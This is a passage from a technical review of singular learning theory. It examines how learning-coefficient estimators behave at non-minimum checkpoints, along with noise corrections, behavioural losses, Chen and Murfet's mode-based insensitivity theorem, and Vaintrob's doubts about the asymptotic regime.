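For a direction with curvature h and slope g, let p = nβh/(nβh + γ), the fraction that the direction contributes to the effective parameter count at a minimum. The standard estimate becomes

p/2 − (nβg)² (1 − p/2) / (nβh + γ)

The first term is the usual tethered coefficient. At high precision, the second term approaches −nβ times the checkpoint's excess loss over the minimum along that direction. If the total excess is 0.01 and nβ is 10,000, the estimate is about 100 too low. Raising nβ increases this error, although it brings the estimate closer to λ when the checkpoint is at a minimum.

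A tighter tether reduces the slope term, but it reduces the curvature term too. When r is small, Cai's expansion gives an estimate of about

nβr² · (½ · sum of the curvatures − nβ‖g‖²)

so tightening the tether further shrinks both parts equally and can't change the sign. Lowering nβ can, because the slope term carries an extra factor of nβ. This may partly explain the stable estimates for the language model, which combine a strong tether with a low nβ. But an estimate in this regime is proportional to the total curvature, so it measures sharpness more than it counts directions.

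### Imai's variance estimator

The standard estimator goes wrong at a checkpoint partly because it needs a reference loss and takes the checkpoint's own. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, avoids the reference by using the variance of the sampled loss instead of its mean:

λ̂ = (nβ)² · variance of the loss

This works because the average loss is approximately L₀ + λ/(nβ), where L₀ is the loss at the minimum. Its derivative with respect to nβ is minus the variance of the loss, so the variance is approximately λ/(nβ)², which does not depend on L₀.

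Imai proves that the estimator converges to λ as n grows, under Watanabe's conditions and with β proportional to 1/log n. Imai fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single normal distribution, for which λ is exactly 3/4. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the estimates averaged 0.835 with 50 samples per dataset and 0.764 with 1,000. Their standard deviation stayed near 0.14, because the random error shrinks only as 1/√(log n). Imai also tested 15 reduced-rank regressions, which are linear networks with one hidden layer. The exact coefficients ranged from 5.5 to 17.5, and every averaged estimate was within 0.35 of the exact value.

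None of these tests involved a checkpoint on a slope. For a linear loss, the variance of g·x under the tethered sampler is r²‖g‖², so Imai's estimator gives +(nβ)²r²‖g‖², the same size as the standard estimate but with the opposite sign. This error can be harder to detect than a negative estimate, because a large positive value looks like a plausible coefficient.

When the loss also curves, the two estimators behave very differently. In the variance estimate, a direction contributes

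p²/2 + (nβg)² γ² / (nβh + γ)³

If the minimum is a distance a away along this direction, the second term is at most about 0.15(a/r)². In a stiff direction the term is nearly zero, because the sampler moves down to the minimum and fluctuates around it.

The ten directions with curvatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁹ show the difference. Let gradient flow start one unit from the minimum in every direction, and measure with nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 1:

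| Training time T | Standard estimate | Variance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −111.6 | 2.25 |
| 100 | −8.95 | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 2.15 |
| 10,000 | 2.19 | 2.05 |
| At the minimum | 2.25 | 2.03 |

The curvatures stay constant and the asymptotic coefficient is always 5, so the rise in the standard estimate comes entirely from the network moving towards its minimum. A rising estimate during training therefore doesn't establish that a network is becoming more complex, even after the estimate turns positive.

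### Mini-batch noise and the MNIST experiment

The variance estimator is sensitive to the random error that comes from evaluating the loss on small batches, as samplers usually do. This error largely averages out of a mean, but it increases the variance, which the estimator multiplies by (nβ)². With nβ = 10,000, an error with a standard deviation of 0.001 adds 100 to the estimate.

Cai's correction evaluates the loss on several fresh batches at each sampled point. The weights don't change between these evaluations, so any spread in the losses is noise. The correction averages the losses at each point, computes the variance of these averages along the chain, and subtracts the variance due to the remaining noise. The result is an unbiased estimate of how much the true loss varied along the chain, whether or not the chain reached equilibrium. The sampler must not use these batches for its updates.

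In a test on the loss u² with artificial noise, the uncorrected estimate was 6.83, and noise should account for 6.25 of that. The corrected estimate was 0.576, close to the 0.554 expected for that sampler's step size.

Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, for 100 epochs (passes through the data). At each epoch, five chains of 100,000 steps started from the saved weights, with nβ = 10,000 and a tether radius equal to the root-mean-square size of the weights. Averages over the five networks were:

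| Epoch | Training loss | Standard estimate | Uncorrected variance | Corrected variance | Noise share of uncorrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

Dividing the first standard estimate by nβ shows that the sampled loss averaged 0.32 below the loss at the checkpoint, so the sampler was in effect still training the network. The average estimate stayed negative through epoch 8.

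The choice of reference loss even determines whether the estimates rise or fall. The standard estimates rise across the three epochs. When Cai instead used the lowest loss on each chain as the reference, the same chains gave 235, 117 and 91. With the lowest loss reached from the final checkpoint as the reference, they gave 4,323, 503 and 91.

The noise correction also changes the trend from epoch 40 to epoch 100, when the uncorrected variance falls in all five networks but the corrected variance rises. In each network, the corrected variance reaches its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, then rises by 28% to 39%. There is good evidence that noise had hidden this rise, because the correction uses the same chains and measures the noise directly. The 77.5% share is specific to this set-up, and at other tether radii it ranged from 62.5% to 88.2%.

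Cai nevertheless declines to call the corrected variance an LLC. That interpretation would require a checkpoint at a minimum and a sampler that stays concentrated around it as nβ goes to infinity. The value also depends heavily on the tether. At epoch 40 it is 65 with half the main radius and 840 with four times the main radius.

A further test raises doubts about the late rise itself. Cai subtracted from each sampled loss the change that the checkpoint's gradient predicts, then recalculated the variance. The rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and tether radius before the subtraction, but in only three afterwards. At the main radius, the average rise of 48 splits into −65 from the remainder, −167 from the linear part and +280 from the correlation between them. Because the correlation is so large, the remainder isn't a clean measure of curvature either. Cai therefore presents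 the corrected variance as a diagnostic for a stated tether radius.

### Sampling at right angles to the gradient

Another fix keeps the training loss but restricts the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient at the checkpoint. A linear loss is constant along these directions, so the estimate is zero, as it should be for a loss with no curvature.

The repair also works well when the loss is an exact quadratic bowl. The slope at the checkpoint is zero within the permitted directions, so only curvature contributes. Removing one direction lowers the tethered coefficient by at most 1/2, which hardly matters in a network whose coefficient is in the hundreds. In the ten-direction example, the estimate would be between 1.75 and 2.25 at every training time, including T = 10, when the standard estimate is −111.6.

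A sampler restricted to directions perpendicular to the gradient at the checkpoint can still move downhill. If the loss near the checkpoint is u − v², for example, the gradient there points along u, but moving along v also lowers the loss. Even when no such direction exists, the gradient turns as the weights move, so a restriction fixed at the start of the chain gradually stops being perpendicular to it. Researchers who tried this method on small networks trained for modular addition found that it made estimates during training more robust, but no theorem gives the value these estimates should have.

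The method measures how tightly the loss constrains the checkpoint in every direction except the one in which the loss falls fastest. This is a reasonable description of local geometry, but it can't replace λ in the free energy formula, because the formula compares regions by their lowest-loss points and a checkpoint on a slope is not the lowest point in its region. The method prevents the sampler from moving in the direction that gradient descent would take next, and at high nβ most of the posterior's weight would also lie further downhill.

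### Replacing the training loss

Bushnaq and colleagues replace the loss with a behavioural loss, which is the average squared distance between a network's outputs and those of the checkpoint over the training inputs. It is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum of its own behavioural loss, however little training it has had. Furman and Lau used the same idea when they relabelled their deep linear networks.

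The new loss also changes which networks count as equivalent. Suppose one weight θ produces the two outputs cos θ and sin θ, and both targets are zero. The training loss is the same for every θ, so its learning coefficient is 0. The behavioural coefficient is 1/2 because the outputs change with θ. The behavioural coefficient is better for someone trying to reverse-engineer the network, because different values of θ give different functions.

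The behavioural coefficient can be smaller than the training-loss coefficient, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it is always at least as large because matching the outputs is a stricter requirement than matching the loss. For example, suppose a model outputs w² for every input and all the targets are −1. The training loss, (w² + 1)², has its minimum at w = 0 and rises from there as 2w², which gives a coefficient of 1/2. The behavioural loss is w⁴, which gives a coefficient of 1/4. The behavioural loss omits the part of the training loss's curvature that comes from the model's remaining errors. This can matter most early in training, when the errors are large.

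Making the checkpoint a minimum doesn't ensure that the sampler stays near it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studied all 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on a task of closing nested brackets. The behavioural loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the tether was tight enough to preserve the predictions, it alone determined how the samples were distributed.

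Ji and colleagues therefore perturbed one component at a time, accepted only small changes in the predictions, and checked how the loss rose. For the smaller perturbations, the rise was almost exactly quadratic, so they could calculate the tethered coefficient at any precision from the curvatures, without a sampler. The coefficient grew roughly as (nβr²)^0.6 as nβr² rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶, or about fourfold for each tenfold increase, and showed no sign of levelling off. The behavioural loss had removed the slope, but the coefficient still depended on the cutoff.

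### What behavioural measures can reveal about preference

The behavioural loss does not depend on the correct answers, so its coefficient alone can't show which solution training favours. The coefficient describes a different learning problem, in which the checkpoint generates the data and a Bayesian learner tries to recover the checkpoint. A network that has learned the wrong answers can have a lower coefficient than one that has learned the right ones.

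The volume of networks that behave alike is more closely related to which solutions training tends to find. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* measures this volume under the distribution used to initialise the weights, which gives the probability that a randomly initialised network behaves nearly the same as the trained one. For the language model Pythia 31M, with a tolerance of 0.01 in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the estimate is about one in 10^360,000,000. According to the "volume hypothesis", gradient descent favours solutions with larger volumes among those that fit the data equally well. If this is right, behavioural volume helps predict which solution training will find.

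The paper tests this by comparing an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained both to fit the training data and to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network ended with the smaller estimated volume, as the hypothesis predicts for a solution that generalises poorly. But for roughly the first 30,000 steps its volume was larger, even though its loss was worse on every dataset. Volume generally shrinks as a network learns, so a larger volume may only mean that a network has learned less. Comparisons are informative only between networks that fit the training data about equally well.

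This is still weak evidence about which networks ordinary training tends to produce, because the poisoned network resulted from the extra training objective rather than from a difference in volume. The result also concerns the volume rather than its exponent, which was close to d/2 for the image classifiers. The networks' volumes therefore differed mainly in the constant factor multiplying the power law, which the learning coefficient leaves out.

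## Does the sampling temperature decide which patterns in the data are counted?

A coefficient measured at low nβ with a strong tether is a poor estimate of λ for the real data. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, defend such measurements as estimates for a simplified version of the data that lacks its weakest patterns. They argue that the sampler responds to this simplified version, and that the temperature sets how weak a pattern must be to be left out.

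This could also explain why estimates stay stable at checkpoints that don't minimise the training loss. Such a checkpoint might still minimise the loss on the simplified data, if those data contain only the patterns the network has learned. Chen and Murfet prove a theorem that supports part of this account, but its conditions exclude many of the settings researchers use.

### Splitting text into strong and weak patterns

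Chen and Murfet start from a table of how often each continuation follows each context. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, illustrate the method with sentences that end in a full stop, after which comes either a capitalised word or a new line. Suppose that half of the sentences are narration and half are dialogue, and that 100 full stops divide as follows:

| Sentence | Capitalised word next | New line next |
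|---|---|---|
| Narration | 30 | 20 |
| Dialogue | 20 | 30 |

The first step is to turn each row into probabilities (0.6 and 0.4, then 0.4 and 0.6) and multiply it by the square root of its context's frequency. Singular value decomposition then writes the table as a sum of simpler tables, each of which pairs a profile over contexts with a profile over continuations and has a strength called its singular value. Chen and Murfet call these pairs modes.

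This table has two modes. The stronger one, with singular value 0.71, gives both continuations a probability of 0.5 after any sentence. The weaker one, with singular value 0.14, adds 0.1 to the probability of a capitalised word after narration and subtracts 0.1 after dialogue. Dropping the weaker mode removes the difference between narration and dialogue.

In larger tables, dropping modes can produce negative probabilities. Chen and Murfet therefore use the probability distribution closest to the real one, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those that the remaining modes can express. They call it the effective true distribution.

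They also computed modes for the Pile, a large collection of English text. One mode links the word "to" with contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected". Its published weights imply that it covers roughly 2,000 two-token contexts. They did not weight contexts by frequency for these tables, so a pattern shared by many rare contexts can rank above one that occurs more often in the text.

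### The insensitivity theorem

Let L be the loss on the real data and L_eff the loss on the effective distribution. The theorem assumes that the two are close everywhere the sampler goes, in two respects:

- Their gradients differ by a vector of length less than A.
- Their values differ by less than B.

A model that satisfies both conditions is "insensitive" to the dropped modes. The theorem also needs M, a bound on how fast the gradient can change (and so on the curvature), and Q, a bound on the length of the gradient. If M·nβ is less than γ, and the step size is constant and small enough, then with high probability

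|λ̂ − λ̂_eff| < nβ·Q·A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B

where λ̂ and λ̂_eff are the SGLD estimates on the real and effective data. (This leaves out small error terms that vanish with enough data and large enough batches. Chen and Murfet acknowledge that needing large batches is a weakness, since the point of SGLD is to use small ones.)

The proof compares two chains that start from the same point and use the same random noise, one on each dataset. At each step, the difference in gradients can push the chains apart by an amount proportional to A. Curvature can widen the gap at a rate of at most M·nβ, while the tether narrows it at rate γ. If γ is larger than M·nβ, the gap stays bounded, and so does the difference between the estimates.

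### Temperature as a setting of resolution

Both terms of the bound grow with nβ, so keeping the bound small at a higher nβ requires smaller A and B, which usually means retaining more modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that the temperature controls the resolution of the measurement, and they expect the estimate to include rarer word pairs as nβ rises.

The full-stop example shows this effect in a model with one weight w, where the log-odds of a capitalised word are w after narration and −w after dialogue. At w = 0 the model predicts 0.5 everywhere, so it has learned the strong mode but not the weak one. This point minimises L_eff but not L, which has a slope of −0.1 there and its minimum at w = 0.405. With γ = 1 and a quadratic approximation to each loss, the standard estimates at w = 0 are:

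| nβ | Estimate on effective data | Estimate on real data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.481 | −1.516 |

At nβ = 1 the weak mode barely affects the estimate, which is almost what it would be if w = 0 were a true minimum. By nβ = 100 the weak mode dominates. This fits Chen and Murfet's explanation of the stable estimates, though they say they have not completely resolved the question. They have not shown that the checkpoints of real networks minimise the loss on any effective distribution.

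The example also shows that a pattern can affect the estimate without adding to the effective dimension. The curvature is 0.25 at the minimum of L_eff and 0.24 at the minimum of L, so the weight adds almost the same amount to the effective dimension whether or not the data contain the weak mode. Removing the mode mainly moves the minimum. The model has not learned the pattern, so the sampler moves towards weights that capture it. This makes the estimate lower on the real data than on the effective data, and the difference grows with nβ.

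A pattern's singular value alone doesn't determine the temperature at which the pattern starts to matter. Chen and Murfet define an absolute bigram as a context with only one possible continuation, where that continuation never follows any other context. Its singular value is the square root of its frequency, so an absolute bigram that makes up 2% of the data has a singular value of 0.14, the same as the contrast between narration and dialogue. But a weight that changes the log-odds only in that rare context has a curvature of at most 0.005, because the other 98% of the data don't constrain it. With γ = 1, the weight for the contrast reaches the tether's cutoff at nβ = 4, while the weight for the rare context reaches it only at nβ = 200 or later.

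### How strong the tether must be

The condition M·nβ < γ means that every curvature in the region must be below γ/(nβ), the tether's cutoff. Chen and Murfet check this condition for the settings they used on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights. Those settings were nβ = 10 and γ = 300, so M must be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but cite a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 150 for a trained image classifier with 270,000 weights. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, which they consider feasible.

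Other published settings are much further from meeting the condition. The language model measurements of Hoogland and colleagues would meet it only if M were below about 4.6, and those of Carroll and colleagues, with nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, only if M were below about 0.0003. If M were 150, γ would have to exceed 4,500 at nβ = 30.

The theorem requires every curvature to be below the cutoff. At a minimum of the loss, even the steepest direction then contributes less than 1/4 to the tethered coefficient, compared with 1/2 in the asymptotic limit. The theorem can therefore show that two measurements agree, but both may be far below the learning coefficient of either distribution.

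The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the proof treats all curvature as if it drove the two chains apart, whereas upward curvature around a minimum pulls them together. On a quadratic loss, a gradient difference of a along a direction of curvature h separates the chains by at most about nβ·a/(nβ·h + γ). With nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and a = 0.001, this bound is 0.001 when h = 1 and 3 when h = 0. A weak tether is therefore harmless if the dropped patterns change the gradient only along strongly curved directions, but risky if they change it along flat ones.

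A simpler argument, which needs no limit on M or A, applies to a sampler at equilibrium. If the two losses differ by less than B everywhere, the two posterior densities differ at every point by a factor of at most exp(2nβ·B). With nβ = 30 and B = 0.001, that is about 6%. If the checkpoint minimises L_eff, the estimates can differ by about 6%, plus at most 0.06 because they average different losses. So it remains plausible that a sampler is insensitive to patterns whose combined effect on the loss is far below 1/(nβ), whatever the strength of the tether. But chains on large networks often stop before equilibrium, and for them there is no such guarantee without the theorem's condition.

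### Are networks insensitive to weak patterns?

Chen and Murfet argue that A and B should be small but do not measure either for a trained network. Their argument about gradients is that a network can't respond to patterns it is unable to learn. It may lack the capacity to memorise more word pairs, or it may need to learn coarse distinctions before finer ones. This is plausible for patterns well beyond the network's current abilities, but less so for the next pattern it will learn, because gradient descent can learn that pattern only if the gradient responds to it.

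Many weak patterns can also matter together even if each is negligible alone, because A and B depend on all the dropped modes combined. The bounds must also hold at every point the sampler visits, and those points can be far from the checkpoint, as Ji and colleagues found for Pythia-1B.

More basically, the argument for a small B assumes a case in which the theorem can't apply. To estimate the effect of the dropped modes, Chen and Murfet suppose they are all absolute bigrams. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and text that carries at least one bit of information per token, they find that the effect should be small for contexts longer than about 33 tokens. But if the mode for an absolute bigram is dropped, all the remaining modes are zero in its context, so they give no probabilities for what comes next and no effective distribution exists. Patterns that share contexts, such as the two modes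 in the full-stop example, can avoid this problem, but they need a different argument.

Later work uses the same modes but doesn't test insensitivity. Gordon and colleagues studied Pythia-14M through its susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond when a particular continuation becomes slightly more common in the data. *Structural Inference* (2025), which introduced the method for language models, describes a susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the local learning coefficient. Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters of continuations with similar susceptibilities, including sentence openings, exponents in formulas and commas in lists of email addresses. They suggest that each cluster reflects a dominant mode but can't check this directly, because computing the modes would require the full distribution of the text.

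### What changes when the temperature varies

In 2025, Chen and Murfet wrote that there had been little study of how temperature affects estimates for transformers, except for tuning samplers. They pointed to Vaintrob's blog post *The generalization phase diagram*, in which he calls varying the temperature a seriously underused technique.

Vaintrob's own account concerns circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. According to *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, raising the temperature switches off the least efficient circuits first. A circuit's efficiency is the improvement in loss it provides divided by its complexity, so a complex circuit for a strong pattern could disappear before a simple circuit for a weak one.

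Two circuits can also handle the same data. For example, a network trained to add numbers modulo a prime can memorise individual sums or learn a general rule. Vaintrob predicts that the memorised sums disappear first as the temperature rises, because each helps with only one sum. The post reports that experiments with Nina Panickssery showed this and that the learning coefficients closely fitted the predictions, but it gives no measurements. If the result is right, temperature affects which method the network uses as well as which patterns it captures.

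*Memorization-generalization in practice* predicts that, for simple algorithms, a plot of the coefficient against the logarithm of the temperature should be mostly flat, with jumps where circuits drop out. Tethered coefficients can also change for other reasons. In a sloppy spectrum, for example, they rise steadily with nβ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* warns that if nβ is too low, the chain may cross into the basin of a different solution, so a jump could mean that the sampler has left the solution under study.

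Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, varied the temperature systematically, though on very small systems. They studied 38,019 finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. All of them classified the same 28 strings correctly but used their internal states differently. They allowed small random errors in each machine's rules and estimated its susceptibilities at 35 values of β up to 1,000. They computed the loss exactly over all the strings, so β plays the role that nβ plays for a network.

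Some differences between machines appeared only at low temperature (high β). One set of machines kept accepted and rejected strings on separate internal paths, and this set split into finer groups at β = 1,000 but not at 1 or 30. Other differences hardly depended on temperature. Machines with the same pair of acceptance times for two test strings were close together at every temperature tested. Among a machine's 20 nearest neighbours, the share with the same pair of times was 89% at β = 1, 88% at β = 67 and 90% at β = 610. For comparison, the largest group with the same pair of times contained 44% of all machines.

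This is evidence that a lower temperature can reveal finer structure, but it doesn't test Chen and Murfet's explanation. The finer groups reflect differences in how machines solve one task, and Snikkers and colleagues did not remove weak patterns from the data or estimate learning coefficients. They found the groups by trial and error in two-dimensional maps, which can create misleading clusters. They also had no reliable check on the sampler at the settings they used. They compared it with a second sampler on one machine, and the results agreed closely under a smoother prior. Under the prior used for the temperature sweep, the similarity fell to 0.49 out of 1, but the second sampler also performed poorly there.

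## Do real networks ever reach the regime where the asymptotic formula holds?

Chen and Murfet keep the asymptotic theory and apply it to simplified data. Dmitry Vaintrob doubts that the large-sample limit describes real networks, even if they learn exactly as a Bayesian would. In his 2025 blog post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory), he accepts that Watanabe's formula holds for any fixed network given enough samples. But he argues that this can require far more samples than is practical, and that the limiting coefficient may provide little information about the network.

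### The order of limits

Watanabe's theorem holds the network fixed while the number of samples grows, so the bound on the free energy formula's error can depend on the number of weights in any way. Networks have so many weights that this error may exceed the terms the formula keeps. According to Vaintrob, the number of samples needed for the formula to hold grows, in the worst case, exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

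The example with curvatures 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on shows how this can happen. With d such directions and γ = 1, the complexity term at very high precision is

(d/2) · log(nβ) − (d(d − 1)/4) · log 10

The second part doesn't depend on n, so it is part of the theorem's bounded remainder. For ten directions it is −51.8, and the leading part comes within 10% of the whole only when nβ exceeds 10⁴⁹. For 20 directions, nβ has to exceed 10¹⁰⁴.

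Real spectra are probably more favorable than this, because a network with more weights may have more closely spaced eigenvalues over much the same range. Vaintrob notes that worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic. But many networks have more weights than training samples. In linear regression, n samples determine at most n directions, so a coefficient measured on the training loss can't exceed n/2, however many weights there are.

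Engineers often enlarge the network when they have more data, so network size and sample size grow together. This matters because, for deep linear networks with a single output, exact calculations give different answers depending on whether the number of samples, the width or the depth goes to infinity first.

Defenders of the theory reply that physicists and statisticians routinely use large-sample expansions, and that only experiments can show where one is accurate. They can point to the switch near 600 samples that the formula predicted for the polygon network. But that network has only 18 weights, so it hardly tests an objection about high dimension, and even there the prediction depended on the constants.

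Comparing two solutions depends on how much each term differs between them. If the misfit and λ log n differ by more than the neglected terms do, the formula ranks the solutions correctly even when its total is badly wrong. Critics expect the neglected terms to matter more in heavily overparameterised networks at the sample sizes where those networks start to generalise. Neither side has measured this in a large network.

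### Small errors remove singularities

Vaintrob's other general objection is that exact singularities are fragile. Someone might explain a network's low effective dimension by an idealised loss with a singularity, but the true loss will differ slightly from it, perhaps because a finite number of units only approximates a smooth function. Almost any such difference, however small, turns the singularity into an ordinary minimum with positive curvature.

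For example, adding 10⁻⁶ · w to the loss w⁴ moves the minimum to about −0.0063, where the curvature is about 0.0005. This raises the learning coefficient from 1/4 to 1/2, although the change is invisible at coarse precision.

Flat directions survive if they come from a symmetry in the architecture, such as rescaling ReLU layers against each other. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, Murfet calls these symmetries "boring". They are enough to make a network singular, but he agrees that they would be a technicality if there were no other degeneracy.

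The linear network with 10 inputs, 3 hidden units and 10 outputs separates the two kinds of degeneracy. Half its number of weights is 30, and Aoyagi's formula gives:

| Rank of the true map | λ | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 28 |
| 1 | 18 | 36 |
| 2 | 22 | 44 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 51 |

Symmetry lowers λ from 30 to 25.5 for every true map. λ drops further to 14 only if the true map's singular values are all exactly zero. If three of them are 10⁻⁶ instead, λ is 25.5. It is also 25.5 if the true map has ten distinct non-zero singular values, since the network's best fit then keeps the largest three. So for almost every true map, λ depends only on the architecture.

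A measurement at finite precision can be more informative than the asymptotic limit. Ignoring a singular value of 0.001 adds about 10⁻⁶ to the squared error, so a sampler can't distinguish it from zero until nβ is around a million. At smaller nβ, the estimate can separate a network that has in effect learned a rank-one map from one that has learned a rank-three map, a difference that would disappear in the limit.

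Some exact degeneracies are more robust than Vaintrob's argument suggests. In the polygon network, the pentagon has three free directions because a ReLU outputs exactly zero over a whole range of weights. Those directions stay free if the input frequencies change slightly, but not if a smooth function replaces the ReLU. Vaintrob's argument is strongest for singularities that depend on an exact cancellation or match between the network and the data.

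### Modular addition: the 2023 estimates

Vaintrob's first test case is addition modulo a prime p, in which sums wrap around (5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7). Networks that learn the general rule, instead of memorising sums, represent the numbers as points on circles. A single network usually learns several versions of the rule, each a separate circuit.

In October 2023, Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery estimated learning coefficients for networks with roughly 500 to 8,000 neurons. For networks that had learned the rule, the estimates, averaged over five runs, rose almost exactly linearly with p and were within about a factor of two of the theoretical values for an idealised network.

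For comparison, they trained networks on random tables, which have no rule to learn. The estimates for these networks rose roughly with the square of the table's side length. For tables up to 25 by 25, they nearly matched the number of memorised entries, apart from a constant offset. The fit was worse for larger tables, where the networks were harder to train to a low loss.

The estimates also hardly depended on how many circuits a network had learned. At the largest prime, runs learned between four and seven circuits, but their estimates stayed within about 10% of each other. Counting the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues would give either zero or a number proportional to the number of circuits, depending on how we treat directions that affect only one circuit.

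These results are good evidence that the estimator responds to how much a network has to store, but weaker evidence for the singular theory. Under almost any reasonable measure, the complexity of a rule that needs a few numbers for each possible input is proportional to p, and that of a memorised table is proportional to p². The constant of proportionality is a more demanding test, and for the general rule it was about twice what the theory gives for one circuit. Vaintrob and Panickssery suggested that the sampler was exploring solutions that use at least two circuits, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

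They also recognised at the time that exact singularities don't occur in real networks. If the singular theory explains the estimates, approximate singularities must have been good enough at the precision they used.

### Modular addition: a cost for every neuron

By 2025, Vaintrob preferred a different explanation, based on mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the many interactions between particles, or here neurons, with their average effect. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) applies this method to grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy after a long period of poor performance. The network in the paper has two layers and is trained with squared error and random noise until it reaches equilibrium.

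In Rubin and colleagues' limit, each hidden neuron's input weights are an independent draw from one shared distribution. The neurons influence each other only through the network's average error. That error and the distribution depend on each other, so the researchers solve for both together.

They work through a case with p = 401 and 1,000 neurons. When the noise variance is above about 0.227, all the neurons fluctuate around zero and none has learned anything useful for addition. Between 0.227 and 0.175, some neurons switch to a periodic pattern that helps with addition, while others stay near zero. The network's error falls by 30% as the noise decreases through this range. Below 0.175, nearly all the neurons follow the periodic pattern.

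This limit differs from Watanabe's, in which the number of neurons stays fixed. When p doubles, the number of sums quadruples, and Rubin and colleagues also multiply the number of neurons by 16.

According to Vaintrob, the leading part of the free energy is then the number of neurons times a fixed amount per neuron. This amount depends on how unlikely the shared distribution is under the prior. It is an integral over that distribution and need not be rational, whereas a learning coefficient always is.

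A much simpler model shows how such a penalty can be much larger than the singular theory's terms. The model has 1,000 neurons with one weight each, every weight has a standard normal prior, and the output is the average of the squared weights. Under the prior, this average is close to 1. The target is 2, and the loss is squared error.

The exact solutions form a sphere. Only one direction leads away from it, so λ = 1/2. But a typical draw from the prior is nowhere near the sphere. The likeliest way to reach it is for every weight to behave like a draw from a normal distribution with variance 2, which costs (1 − log 2)/2, or about 0.153, per neuron. Approximating the integral over the average square gives:

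| Sampling precision nβ | Coefficient | Complexity term | λ log(nβ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.4 | 67 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 14.3 | 140 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 154 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 158 | 6.9 |

At coarse precision, the coefficient is more than 80 times λ. At a precision of one million, it has nearly converged to 1/2, but λ log(nβ) still makes up only 4% of the complexity term. It would exceed the per-neuron contribution only once nβ passed 10¹³³, and that threshold grows exponentially with the number of neurons. So an accurate estimate of λ doesn't guarantee that λ log n is the main part of a solution's complexity.

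Tethering the weights to one solution doesn't remove the problem. A tether with radius 1 would by itself raise the average square from 2 to about 3, because random displacements in 1,000 directions nearly always lengthen the weight vector. The loss then has to counteract that increase.

It is less clear that the modular addition networks of 2023 behaved this way. Vaintrob describes the mean-field predictions as confirmed by experiment, but Rubin and colleagues compare them with 200 trained networks on another task, learning a cubic polynomial. For modular addition, they solve their equations numerically and find weight patterns consistent with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov. They use an unusual sixth-power penalty on the weights to make the equations tractable, though they report similar qualitative results with a more natural one.

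The 2023 networks used a different activation function and were trained in the ordinary way. Their estimated coefficients rose only slightly when the number of weights more than tripled. A fixed contribution from each neuron would suggest a larger rise, unless that contribution shrank as the network widened. Nobody appears to have measured the coefficient in the exact setting the mean-field theory describes.

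The mean-field approach can also account for a preference for simple functions without singularities. *generalization and infinite width* (Vaintrob, 2026) explains a result by Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni about functions of yes-or-no inputs, under priors that restrain the weights more strongly as the network widens. If a network can learn such a function with width and training data at most polynomial in the number of inputs, an infinitely wide network can also learn it from at most polynomially much data. Hänni's talk slides, *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, present a related result that functions computable by small circuits need little training data, even when the network has far more weights than it needs. Vaintrob has since announced further papers, written with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, that find a similar preference under various reasonable priors.

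These results also rely on a limit, infinite width, and Vaintrob acknowledges that real networks are not close to it. The bounds in the paper with Hänni also grow exponentially with depth. In a narrow network, a single neuron may perform a function by itself, which breaks the assumption that neurons are interchangeable draws. Still, an idealised model can be useful outside its limit. *mean field sequence an introduction* claims that a mean-field analysis would have revealed the modular addition algorithm "for free", even if nobody had found it by studying a trained network.

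### A matrix with no gap

Vaintrob considers a second case more damaging. In this case, a network with two trainable matrices has to make their product match a fixed matrix. Vaintrob takes this as a rough model of what one part of a larger network learns, and assumes that the fixed matrix resembles those found in trained networks. In many of those matrices, most of the singular values follow a power law, with the i-th largest being about i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5.

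To apply the singular theory at finite precision, one has to choose a rank k, keep the k largest singular values and treat the rest as zero. This works if the loss difference the sampler can resolve, 1/(nβ), is well above the squares of the dropped values and well below the squares of the kept ones.

A power law has no such gap. With α = 0.4, the 100th singular value is 0.1585 and the 101st is 0.1579. Their squares are 0.0251 and 0.0249, so any precision that clearly resolves the 100th also resolves the 101st. The largest gap is between the first two squares, 1 and 0.57, which differ by less than a factor of two.

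The choice of rank affects the answer. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices with 1,000 hidden units, Aoyagi's formula gives:

| Singular values kept | λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 375,000 |
| 100 | 398,750 |
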